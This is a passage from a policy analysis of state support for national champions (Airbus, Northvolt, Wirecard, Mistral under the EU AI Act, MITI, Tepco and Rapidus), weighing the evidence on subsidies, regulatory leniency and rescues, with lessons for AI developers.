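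A 1992 agreement with the United States limited launch aid, the government loans Airbus used to develop new planes, to a third of a plane's development costs. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2011 the WTO's appeal judges confirmed that governments had lent on better terms than private investors would have offered, and that the aid had cost Boeing sales. They overturned a finding that some of the aid was a prohibited export subsidy. The WTO later allowed the United States to impose tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year. In a separate case it found that Boeing had also received unlawful subsidies, including research money from NASA, and allowed the EU to retaliate against about $4 billion of American goods. The two sides agreed in 2021 to suspend the tariffs for five years.

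Economists have used simulations of what would have happened without Airbus to estimate whether it was worth the money. Baldwin and Krugman (1988) modelled the A300's competition with the Boeing 767. They found that airlines gained from lower prices and Boeing lost profits, but it was unclear whether Europe gained overall after paying the subsidies. Klepper (1990) was more pessimistic, because dividing the market meant each manufacturer built fewer planes and had higher costs. Neven and Seabright (1995) thought Europe had probably gained, mostly by taking profits from American manufacturers.

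These estimates predate Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Without Airbus, airlines might now have only one supplier of large planes, which makes the subsidies look better than they did in 1995. But Airbus had taken sales from McDonnell Douglas, so it may have helped cause the merger.

### Northvolt

*Bankruptcy of Swedish manufacturer Northvolt* (Bardella, 2025) called the company's collapse the crash of the "Airbus of batteries". Northvolt was supposed to give European carmakers an alternative to Chinese and Korean suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that Europe made about 3% of the world's battery cells, against a European target of a quarter of the market by 2030.

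Northvolt raised about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Northvolt's Champions Are in No Rush to Save Swedish Battery Firm* (2024). It expanded quickly because it needed scale to match its rivals' costs, but its main factory in northern Sweden produced far fewer cells than planned, and BMW cancelled an order. Northvolt also could not access a $5 billion loan package it had announced in January 2024, which suggests that its lenders were not counting on a government rescue. It filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States that November with about $30 million in cash and $5.84 billion of debt (Euronews, 2024), and went bankrupt in Sweden the following March.

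The public money came from several sources:

| Source | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| German state bank KfW | €600 million bond | About €330 million spent; €222 million due to be returned |
| European Investment Bank | €942.6 million of loans | The EU budget had guaranteed $313 million of the debt still unpaid in November 2024 |
| Swedish state pension funds | 5.8 billion kronor | Invested in Northvolt's shares and convertible debt |
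| Swedish government | 600 million kronor of grants | Paid before the bankruptcy |
| Swedish National Debt Office | $1.5 billion guarantee | Never used |

Pension funds had invested nearly ten times as much in Northvolt as the company received in grants. Sweden's finance minister dismissed talk of huge sums of taxpayers' money, which was fair if only the grants are counted. AP2's *Comment from 4 to 1 Investments on Northvolt* gives the pension funds' investment, and the European Parliament's *Control of the financial activities of the European Investment Bank* gives the total for the European Investment Bank's loans.

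Sweden's National Debt Office ruled out using a state guarantee to keep Northvolt going because the guarantee covered loans for an expansion that Northvolt had stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Northvolt Told $1.5 Billion Loan Guarantee Is Out of Reach* (2024). A guarantee for the company as a whole would have been harder to withhold.

Swedish politicians also remembered the 1970s, when the government spent billions of dollars trying to save the country's shipyards, which employed about 30,000 people, and most of the industry disappeared anyway. A later government let the carmaker Saab collapse in 2011. Northvolt's owners gave ministers little reason to change course, since BMW refused to invest more and Volkswagen, the largest shareholder, would not say whether it would. The government also relied on the votes of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party that opposed funding green projects.

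Ministers still thought batteries mattered. Deputy Prime Minister Ebba Busch warned that Chinese ownership of Northvolt would be "dangerous", according to Norran's *Ebba Busch* (2025). The American company Lyten instead completed its purchase of the Swedish sites in February 2026, as Electrek's *Lyten completes takeover of Northvolt battery sites in Sweden* (2026) reported. It planned to restart production one line at a time. Sweden therefore kept the chance of a battery industry without rescuing Northvolt's shareholders, although the bankruptcy affected about 5,000 employees.

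Germany took the larger risk. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Northvolt-Wandelanleihe* (2026), a government reply to MPs, explains how the government decided in 2023 to finance a Northvolt factory at Heide, in northern Germany, through a convertible bond. The accounting firm PwC simulated Northvolt's future value 20,000 times. The company could not repay the bond in full in 14% of the simulations, a risk PwC called acceptable. But PwC had used a group of publicly traded companies to estimate how much Northvolt's value might vary, and the business plan assumed that Northvolt would be among the world's ten largest battery producers within three or four years.

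Public money helped Northvolt to start another large factory before its first one, in Sweden, worked. The economics ministry knew that the Swedish factory was having trouble and considered this normal for a young company. It was reassured that more than 30 private investors, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, were investing on the same terms. The finance ministry did not assess the risks itself. According to press reports that the MPs cited, federal auditors later found that the economics ministry had acted largely on the "principle of hope".

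The damage was limited because Northvolt was required to pass the money on to a separate German company that was building the factory. That company stayed solvent when its parent failed, so it could return what it had not spent. Noerr (2026), the law firm advising it, said in April that the company had already returned €153 million. The factory itself was a poor investment. Tageblatt's *Lyten übernimmt Northvolt-Gelände wohl für 60 Millionen Euro* (2026) put the price of the site at about €60 million, less than a fifth of what the project had reportedly spent.

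Lenders should be careful about treating Northvolt as a precedent, because a government that refuses one rescue may still spend heavily on the next champion. Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said in January 2025 that if other countries intervened more, Europe would have to think about how to combine public and private money (Bloomberg Government, *Swedish Premier Says Northvolt Teaches Lessons to Europe*, 2025).

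### What happens across many companies

Famous cases are a poor guide to how well subsidies usually work, because people remember Concorde and Airbus and forget the rest. Comparing larger numbers of companies introduces a selection problem, as governments often help companies because they are failing.

Suppose healthy companies grow by 5% a year, ailing ones shrink by 10%, and aid adds 4 percentage points to any company's growth. If the government helps only the ailing companies, they shrink by 6% while the others grow by 5%. Comparing the two groups makes it look as if aid reduced growth by 11 points, when it actually added 4. If the government backs only promising companies, the same comparison overstates the benefit of aid.

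Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, review newer studies that try to get around this problem. One way is to study aid that depended on something other than a company's prospects. Criscuolo and colleagues (2019) used changes in EU rules that altered which areas of Britain could receive investment subsidies. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points of the investment increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. But the whole effect came from small companies, as large ones took the money without hiring more people. The subsidies also did not make companies more productive.

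Lane studied South Korea, which began promoting heavy industries such as steel and shipbuilding in 1973, partly because it feared losing American military protection. Those industries grew faster than others and stayed ahead after the programme ended. Research on Chinese shipbuilding found that subsidies won China a large share of the world market, but that much of the money went to inefficient shipyards. Juhász and her colleagues conclude that industrial policy has a better record than economists used to think, and that the results depend heavily on how governments design it.

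The most relevant study for national champions is *Industrial Policy and Competition* by Aghion and colleagues (2015). It uses data on all medium-sized and large industrial companies in China from 1998 to 2007, and measures competition by companies' markups over their costs. Subsidies and tax breaks were associated with faster productivity growth where competition was strong. They also worked better when officials spread them across many companies or favoured younger and more productive ones, which is close to the opposite of choosing a champion. Capable local officials may have both encouraged competition and chosen good companies to help, so the study cannot fully rule out selection effects.

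These findings make OpenAI's request for a wider tax credit look less promising. The credit would mostly benefit very large companies, which might have built many of the same data centres without it.

### When could governments stop paying?

Selling to export customers made Airbus a better company but did not end its subsidies. European governments still gave launch aid for the A350, which entered service in 2015, when Airbus was already selling as many planes as Boeing. Governments had agreed to share the risk of each new model, and Airbus kept developing new ones. But the aid for each model was limited, and governments could refuse the next request without destroying the company.

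A government can withdraw support more easily when it has committed a fixed sum to a particular project and private investors lose their money first. It also helps if another company can take over the factories, or if customers can buy the product elsewhere. When Northvolt failed, European carmakers could turn to Asian battery suppliers, though Europe had wanted to avoid depending on them. An outside authority that can refuse aid is useful too, but the Commission's treatment of Bull suggests that such an authority will often find an exception. Agreements between governments can make withdrawal harder if they commit everyone to continue, as the Concorde treaty did.

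Leading AI developers currently look more like Airbus than CII because they sell to millions of private customers, many of them abroad, who can switch to rivals. Large government purchases of computing power could weaken this competitive pressure if they replaced private demand instead of adding to it. The danger would be greatest after a crash, when private customers had cut their spending and officials were choosing which developers' capacity to buy.

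## Wirecard and Mistral: did home-grown firms get lighter rules?

Bull, Airbus and Northvolt all received public money, but a government can also shield a national champion from investigators or new laws. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, acted against people who had accused the payments company Wirecard of fraud, and the company collapsed the following year. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for general-purpose AI models out of a European law, partly to help the French developer Mistral and its German rival Aleph Alpha.

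BaFin seems to have made an honest but biased mistake. The three governments were bargaining over a law and did not get most of what they asked for.

### How BaFin responded to reports of fraud

Wirecard processed card payments for shops and websites. Its reported revenue grew from €272 million in 2010 to €2 billion in 2018, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (European Securities and Markets Authority, 2020). In September 2018 Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies.

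Much of Wirecard's business appears never to have existed. The company had no licence to process payments in many countries outside the EU, so it said that partner companies there processed them. In April 2019 the Financial Times reported that three of these partners had accounted for 95% of Wirecard's operating profit in 2016. The newspaper's reporters visited partners' addresses in Dubai and the Philippines and found tiny offices or none at all.

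The newspaper had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. On January 30, 2019, it reported suspicions of forged contracts in Singapore. Two days later BaFin began investigating whether someone was manipulating Wirecard's share price. On February 18 it banned short selling of Wirecard shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against a group of investors and two journalists.

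A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less and keep the difference. Short sellers can make money by spreading false rumours or by exposing a real fraud, so BaFin could not tell from their motives whether the accusations were true.

Three days before the ban, BaFin responded to the accusations by asking the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body that checked listed companies' accounts, to examine Wirecard's. But FREP did not extend its examination to the partner companies until the end of October. It then waited to finish until the accounting firm KPMG had completed an investigation that Wirecard itself had commissioned.

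KPMG reported in April 2020 that Wirecard could not produce bank statements for about €1 billion that trustees supposedly held for it. In June, Wirecard's auditor, EY, told the company that confirmations of €1.9 billion were forgeries. Wirecard admitted on June 22 that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. It owed creditors almost $4 billion, according to Euronews (2021).

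### Why did BaFin believe the company?

The German parliament's inquiry into Wirecard published its final report in June 2021. Three opposition parties, the liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens, gave a harsher verdict in a separate statement, *Sondervotum* (2021). They partly blamed "the longing for a digital national champion", as translated in BloombergQuint's *German Siege Mentality Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*.

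According to the three parties, BaFin based its ban on a story Wirecard had made up. The company told prosecutors in Munich that Financial Times staff had offered the news agency Bloomberg a bribe to join the negative coverage, and that Bloomberg wanted €6 million from Wirecard to turn the offer down. The prosecutors passed this on to BaFin without checking it. Staff at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, wrote an opinion firmly opposing a ban, but their superiors held it back.

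BaFin had to choose between two unlikely explanations. Either one of Germany's leading companies had invented much of its business, or journalists at a respected newspaper had conspired with investors to ruin it. The three parties argue that only prejudice against British and American critics can explain why BaFin ruled out fraud. That is probably too strong, because EY had approved Wirecard's accounts and FREP had found nothing wrong with the 2014 accounts. The parties also had a political reason to be harsh, since Olaf Scholz, whose finance ministry oversaw BaFin, was running for chancellor that year.

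ESMA found more mundane causes. BaFin and FREP misunderstood each other's roles in dealing with fraud, and both said they lacked the power to order a forensic investigation. The BaFin team responsible for company accounts did not know about some of the press reports, even ones that were followed by a sharp fall in the share price.

There is some evidence of conflicts of interest. Members of BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not track its employees' shareholdings. BaFin also sent the Finance Ministry at least 17 reports about Wirecard, some before it acted. ESMA found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions, but its reviewers had no full record of phone calls between the ministry and BaFin. They also did not assess the short-selling ban, which ESMA had endorsed in 2019. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' association, regretted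 that the review had not examined how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings.

Politicians helped Wirecard more openly. Chancellor Angela Merkel lobbied for the company on a visit to China in September 2019, and the trip raised questions during the inquiry, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Wirecard had also hired former politicians from Merkel's party and its Bavarian sister party as lobbyists.

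Even so, capture is a poor explanation of BaFin's behaviour. BaFin asked for an examination of Wirecard's accounts and, two weeks before EY reported the forgeries, filed a criminal complaint against the company for misleading investors. A regulator that served Wirecard would hardly have done either. BaFin seems to have believed that it was protecting the market, but it erred by demanding much less proof from a German success story than from the company's foreign critics.

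The ban probably increased the losses. The FDP, the Left and the Greens say that investors took it as a sign that Wirecard was sound, and that the company used it to raise more money. Later in 2019 Wirecard raised €900 million in a deal with the Japanese investor SoftBank and €500 million from a bond sale. EY's approval of the accounts in April must have reassured investors too. This is different from ordinary moral hazard because Wirecard's problems had begun years before the ban, which gave the company more time and left investors with more to lose.

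### Germany let Wirecard fail

The German government did not rescue Wirecard. Shops could switch to other payment companies, and a rescue would have meant replacing money that had never existed. A subsidiary of the state bank KfW lost about €90 million it had lent to Wirecard, and the state did not protect other lenders or shareholders. Investors were set to lose most of their money, according to The Irish Times' *German finance minister Olaf Scholz rejects blame for Wirecard scandal*.

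Scholz blamed EY and denied that the government was responsible. His state secretary, Jörg Kukies, told the inquiry that Germany's laws and institutions had been unable to prevent such a case, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Endgültiges Stenografisches Protokoll 19/42 II* (2021). BaFin's president and the deputy responsible for the ban left. In May 2021 parliament passed a law that ended the private panel's role and gave BaFin wider powers to investigate accounts, according to *Materialien zum Fall Wirecard* (2021) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

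Germany was therefore strict with Wirecard only once there was no working business left to protect. A working company with damaging secrets would have been a harder test of Germany's willingness to enforce its rules against a home-grown firm.

### What France, Germany and Italy wanted from the AI Act

In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators had to decide whether the law should also cover the general-purpose models behind products like it. The European Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the talks for the member states, wanted stricter duties for the most powerful models. These included testing before release and outside audits afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law.

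In November 2023 three of the EU's largest countries, Italy, France and Germany, objected. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), their governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of safety tests. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem.

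Officials from the Parliament walked out of a meeting over the change, as Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reported.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called it a U-turn made under pressure from the countries' own AI companies, and Verfassungsblog named Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral was only about seven months old, but Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a shareholder and adviser. He argued publicly against the proposed rules.

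### The case for lighter rules

The governments said they wanted European developers to emerge and compete, and that heavy rules would hinder them. Compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If testing and paperwork cost €5 million a year, a developer with €50 million of revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with €50 billion would spend 0.01%. According to DailyAI, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications instead of the technology if it wanted to compete at the top level.

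This is a good argument against imposing the same heavy duties on everyone, but a weaker one against tiers, because the strictest duties would have fallen mostly on large American developers. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the governments feared customers would then trust smaller European companies less. That concern is reasonable, but companies could have dealt with it by volunteering to meet the stricter standard.

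Mistral also planned to build much larger models, so it was protecting its future business as well as its current one. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, was trained with enough computing power to fall into the Act's stricter tier.

Regulating only applications would also have moved costs to other European companies. A small firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained the model, so the firm would struggle to find and fix dangerous faults.

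### The demand and the final law

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law the following year.

| Issue | What the three governments proposed | What the Act says |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Information | A model card | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
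| Tiers | None | Extra duties for models that pose systemic risk |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The governments lost on the main points. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes that the EU now has enforceable rules with penalties. But the governments got some of what they wanted. The Act gives codes an important role, and it exempts many open-source models, which Mistral was known for, from some paperwork. Developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines.

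The fines support part of the governments' argument. The maximum fine for a developer with €100 million of revenue is €15 million, or 15% of its revenue, compared with 3% for a very large company.

### Mistral after the deal

In February 2024, less than three months after the political agreement, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would sell Mistral's models through its cloud service and invest €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had used the promise of European independence to win concessions that also helped a large American company. The investment was too small to give Microsoft control, since investors had valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December. Still, the partnership showed that helping a European developer does not necessarily reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

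Mistral later found more money in Europe. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris from banks that included France's state-owned Bpifrance. The Act clearly did not put investors off, although nobody knows how much Mistral would have raised without it.

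Governments have become customers as well as supporters. In November 2025 France and Germany announced plans to use software from Mistral and the German company SAP in their public administrations. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the military access to Mistral's models. Aleph Alpha, the other company the governments had tried to protect, had by late 2024 moved away from competing to build the largest models and towards helping organisations use AI, so it no longer had much need of that protection.

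### Which rules did the EU delay?

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Commission refused, and the duties for models took effect on schedule in August. Mistral signed the code of practice for those duties, while Meta declined to.

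Four months later the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules, a day after France and Germany had called for a 12-month postponement. The Parliament and the member states agreed on the changes in May 2026:

- Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027.
- Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.
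- Companies got a few more months to start marking AI-generated content from existing systems.
- The EU added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent.

The delays mostly help companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes, including American ones. They did not apply to the duties on AI developers that France, Germany and Italy had fought over in 2023. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so the EU had a practical reason to wait. The delays are therefore weak evidence that the EU was protecting Mistral.

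### Was it capture?

The 2023 dispute looks like ordinary bargaining. The governments argued for a weaker law, and other institutions that cared less about Mistral rejected most of their proposal. The governments did not publish a finding that a model was safe or ignore a violation. Cédric O's role is a fair reason for suspicion, because a former minister can get officials to listen when other business owners cannot. But France had wanted a strong technology industry long before Mistral existed, so its government might have taken the same position without the company's lobbying.

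The risk of leniency could grow as French ministries come to rely on Mistral's models. One safeguard is that the Commission, not a French agency, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Wirecard's supervisor, by contrast, was German and answered to a German ministry. Commission officials have less reason than French officials to be proud of a French company, although the Commission did make an exception to its state-aid rules for Bull.

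## Japan's industrial policy, Tepco and Rapidus

Wirecard's supervisor answered to a ministry that was proud of the company. Similarly, Japan's nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. That ministry, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), renamed the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001, had spent decades steering money and technology towards industries it favoured. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. The state then rescued the plant's owner, Tepco, so that the company could compensate the victims.

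MITI's subsidies probably did less for Japan's growth than their reputation suggests, although some of its research projects helped. METI is now spending far more on one new chipmaker, Rapidus, than MITI spent on either of its famous computer projects.

### How MITI steered industry

Japan was short of foreign currency in the 1950s, and companies needed MITI's approval to import machinery or license foreign patents. The ministry could therefore decide who got new technology. Tariffs and quotas kept out imports, and foreign companies needed permission to build factories. In 1960, IBM got permission to make computers in Japan only after agreeing to license its patents to Japanese rivals.

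Cheap credit came mainly from the state-owned Japan Development Bank. Its loans were often a small part of what a company borrowed, but private banks took them as a sign of official favour and lent more. In 1961 MITI helped computer makers set up a leasing company, which used Development Bank loans to buy their machines and rent them to customers.

France had relied mainly on CII, while MITI usually helped several competing companies, though not always by choice. In the early 1960s MITI drafted a bill to let it limit the number of carmakers. Parliament did not pass the bill, and Honda, then a motorcycle company, started selling cars in 1963.

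### The VLSI and Fifth Generation projects

As Japan opened its markets, MITI lost many of these powers and relied more on joint research. Two of its projects had very different results.

| | VLSI project | Fifth Generation project |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1976–1980 | 1982–1992 |
| Cost | About ¥70 billion | About ¥54 billion |
| Government's share | About ¥30 billion, as interest-free loans | Nearly all |
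| Aim | Better methods for making memory chips | Computers that could reason, translate and understand speech |
| Commercial result | Japanese companies led the world in memory chips | Almost no sales |

VLSI stands for very large-scale integration, which means fitting a very large number of transistors on a chip. Japanese companies feared that IBM was about to build computers from such chips. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba sent about 100 researchers to a shared laboratory to work on problems that all five had, such as printing finer patterns on silicon. The project produced about 1,000 patents. It also gave the camera maker Nikon its first customer for a machine that prints those patterns, and Nikon became a leading supplier of them. By the early 1980s Japanese companies had about 70% of the world market for the latest memory chips.

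It is less clear how much of that success came from the project. Callon argues in *Divided Sun* (1995) that the companies resisted working together and did most of the research in their own laboratories. They already made memory chips and were investing much more of their own money than the government lent them. The strongest argument for the project is probably its work on manufacturing equipment, because no single chipmaker would have wanted to pay for machines that its rivals could then buy.

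The Fifth Generation project tried to build AI. Its researchers expected intelligent programs to work by logical deduction from large stores of facts, and designed special computers with many processors to do this quickly. They hoped to translate between languages with 90% accuracy, using a vocabulary of 100,000 words. MITI had wanted companies to share the cost, but they declined.

The researchers did build the computers, the largest with 512 processors, along with programs for legal reasoning and for comparing genetic sequences. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialized ones, and the project's software ran only on its own machines. In 1992 MITI offered the software to anyone for free. The project had trained several hundred researchers, which was of some value to the companies that later employed them.

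MITI was right that computers would one day translate and understand speech, but the method that eventually worked was training neural networks on large amounts of data. In the VLSI project, officials and companies had known roughly what they needed to make and who would buy it. MITI ignored a useful warning when the companies refused to pay for the Fifth Generation.

The project had more influence abroad. American researchers cited it as evidence that Japan might win a race in AI, and the US Defense Department spent about $1 billion over the following decade on its own programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Competition with Japan justified this spending, but Japan turned out to be a much weaker rival than it had looked.

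### Did MITI pick winners?

Beason and Weinstein (1996), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan*, tested MITI's record across the whole economy. They compared the growth and productivity of 13 sectors from 1955 to 1990 with the help each received through Japan Development Bank loans, subsidies, protection from imports and tax relief.

Government help went disproportionately to slow-growing sectors. Electrical machinery, which includes electronics, grew fastest but ranked in the lower half for help. Mining grew slowly and ranked near the top for cheap loans and subsidies. Beason and Weinstein also found no evidence that help made a sector more productive. The government seems to have been responding to struggling industries and their voters more than choosing the industries of the future.

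One reply from MITI's defenders is that the 13 sectors are too broad to show what the ministry was doing. Suppose computer makers accounted for a tenth of electrical machinery sales and got subsidies worth 5% of their own sales, while the rest of the sector got nothing. The sector's average would be 0.5%, well below that of a mining industry that got 2%, even though MITI had favoured computers. Anchordoguy's *Computers, Inc.* (1989) examines only the computer industry and concludes that it would not have survived competition from IBM without protection and cheap finance.

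The data also leave out much of what MITI did, including its control of foreign technology and its research projects. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that companies that took part in more government-backed projects spent more on research and got more patents from it. The companies that joined may have been better at research anyway, a problem the paper's methods reduce but don't remove.

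Another reply is that money for declining industries was meant instead to let them shrink without mass unemployment. That is a fair defence of the spending, but anyone who makes it concedes that most of the help was not what made Japan rich. MITI may have done some good in computers and chips while wasting money elsewhere. Its record is weak evidence that officials can tell which companies a country will need.

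### Why Tepco's regulator was weak

Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas, so after the oil crises of the 1970s its governments treated nuclear power as a matter of national security. In 2010 the industry ministry, METI, planned to raise nuclear power's share of electricity from under 30% to about half by 2030. Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) had 17 reactors and supplied about a third of the country's electricity. Households in the Tokyo area could not buy power from anyone else.

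The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of METI. Officials moved between the agency and offices that promoted nuclear power, and some senior officials later took jobs at electricity companies. In 2000 an inspector told the ministry that Tepco had hidden cracks in its reactors. The authorities gave the inspector's name to Tepco and took two years to make the case public. Tepco's president then resigned, and by April 2003 all 17 of its reactors had stopped for checks. Regulators could therefore be strict once a scandal was public.

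Warnings about tsunamis were not public in the same way:

- In 2002 a government panel estimated a 20% chance over 30 years of a major tsunami-causing earthquake somewhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima.
- By 2006 Tepco and the agency knew that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all its power, which it needed to cool the reactors.
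- In 2008 Tepco's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the matter further and did not build new defences in the meantime.
- On March 7, 2011, Tepco told the agency about the 15.7-metre estimate. A wave of roughly that height struck four days later.

Parliament set up an independent commission, led by the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,000 people. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. It described regulatory capture in unusual detail. In the early 1990s, for example, a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of power, and then asked the electricity companies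 to write the justification.

This is much better evidence of capture than anything in the Wirecard case, because the regulator had relied on the companies' reasoning instead of doing its own. Experts disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and in 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, since a sea wall designed from the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual wave, which was larger and came from a different direction. But Tepco could have put backup generators on higher ground and made the buildings watertight, which would have helped against many kinds of flood.

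### Did Tepco expect a rescue?

Japanese law made Tepco liable without limit for damage from a nuclear accident, while US law caps a nuclear company's liability. However, Tepco had to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover for each plant, and the law said the government would help with damage beyond that if parliament agreed. Compensation has since passed ¥11 trillion, so the cover would have paid for about 1% of it. A company in that position could ignore most of the cost of a very large accident, whether the state rescued it or let it go bankrupt.

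Even so, there is little sign that Tepco's executives were counting on a rescue when they put off the work. They seem to have thought that a huge tsunami was very unlikely, and that a shutdown was the more immediate worry. An earthquake in 2007 had shut Tepco's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and pushed the company into a loss. A former manager later told prosecutors that the company feared having to close Fukushima Daiichi as well until it had finished any new defences. The commission likewise found that the companies opposed new rules because they feared closures and lawsuits.

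Weak regulation allowed Tepco's managers to make this mistake, but other companies under the same law and regulator were more careful. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, and the plant shut down safely although it was closer to the earthquake than Tepco's. The owner of the Tokai plant had recently raised a wall around its cooling pumps, which saved enough of them to keep the reactor cool.

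### Who paid for the rescue?

Some economists wanted Tepco to go through bankruptcy, but the government feared blackouts and the loss of the staff who were trying to control the reactors. An ordinary bankruptcy could also have left the accident's victims with very little, because Tepco's bondholders, who were owed about ¥5 trillion, had a legal claim on its assets ahead of the victims.

In September 2011 the government created a fund that gives Tepco grants to pay compensation. The grants do not count as debt, so the claims do not make Tepco insolvent. Tepco and the other nuclear companies repay the fund over decades. The state at first let the fund provide up to ¥5 trillion, and by 2023 had raised the limit to ¥15.4 trillion. In July 2012 the fund also bought ¥1 trillion of new Tepco shares, which gave it just over half the votes and the right to increase that to more than two-thirds by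 converting some of its shares.

| Group | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Bondholders and banks | Tepco kept paying them in full |
| Shareholders | Kept their shares, which had lost more than 90% of their value by mid-2012 |
| Senior managers | Left the company; courts acquitted the three who stood trial |
| Electricity customers | Paid higher prices, including customers of other nuclear companies |
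| Taxpayers | Paid the fund's interest and bear the risk that Tepco's shares lose value |
| Victims | Received far more than Tepco could have paid alone |

Of the companies covered so far, only Tepco caused a national catastrophe and then got a direct state rescue. The rescue helped the victims, but it also protected lenders who had taken a commercial risk. The government could have paid the victims itself and made the lenders share the loss. In May 2011 a minister suggested that banks forgive some of Tepco's debt, but they did not, and the government did not force them to.

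### A stricter regulator

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced the old agency. It is independent of METI, and its staff may not return to offices that promote nuclear power. The following year it set new standards for protection against earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. From September 2013 to August 2015 Japan had no reactor running. By early 2026 companies had restarted only 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster.

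The new regulator was strict with Tepco even though the state now held most of the company's voting rights. The government planned to recover about ¥4 trillion of clean-up costs by selling its Tepco shares at a profit, and the shares would be worth more if the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant reopened. In 2021 the regulator barred Tepco from operating the plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In one of those failures, an employee used a colleague's pass to enter the control room. Tepco restarted one of the plant's reactors in January 2026.

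So a government can own a company and still regulate it strictly if the regulator does not answer to the officials who manage the investment. But it may take a disaster to create such a regulator, and the pressure to relax the rules returns. In 2023 parliament let METI approve running reactors beyond 60 years by not counting time they had spent shut down. The regulator still has to inspect old reactors, but one of its five commissioners voted against the change.

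Strict regulation also did harm. METI estimated that replacing nuclear power with imported fuel cost an extra ¥3.6 trillion in the year to March 2014. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the resulting deaths outnumbered those from the accident. Some closures were necessary to check the plants, but the study gives good reason to count the harm from delay when judging a safety rule.

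### Rapidus

METI's current champion is Rapidus, which eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded in 2022. It wants to make chips in Hokkaido with "2-nanometre" technology, among the most advanced in production. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, and Japan wants a supplier that a war there could not cut off. But TSMC is building a factory in southern Japan that should make slightly less advanced chips from about 2028, so Japan would still have some domestic supply if Rapidus failed.

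In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2025), the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail". Ministers rarely come so close to saying that a company is too important to fail.

By June 2026 the government had provided Rapidus with ¥2.6 trillion, or about $16 billion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Most of this supported research and equipment, while ¥250 billion bought shares, Argus Media's *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) put the planned total at about ¥2.9 trillion and the amount needed for stable production at roughly ¥5 trillion. Private shareholders had put in about ¥175 billion, or ¥7 for every ¥100 from the state, whereas companies had paid more than half the cost of the VLSI project.

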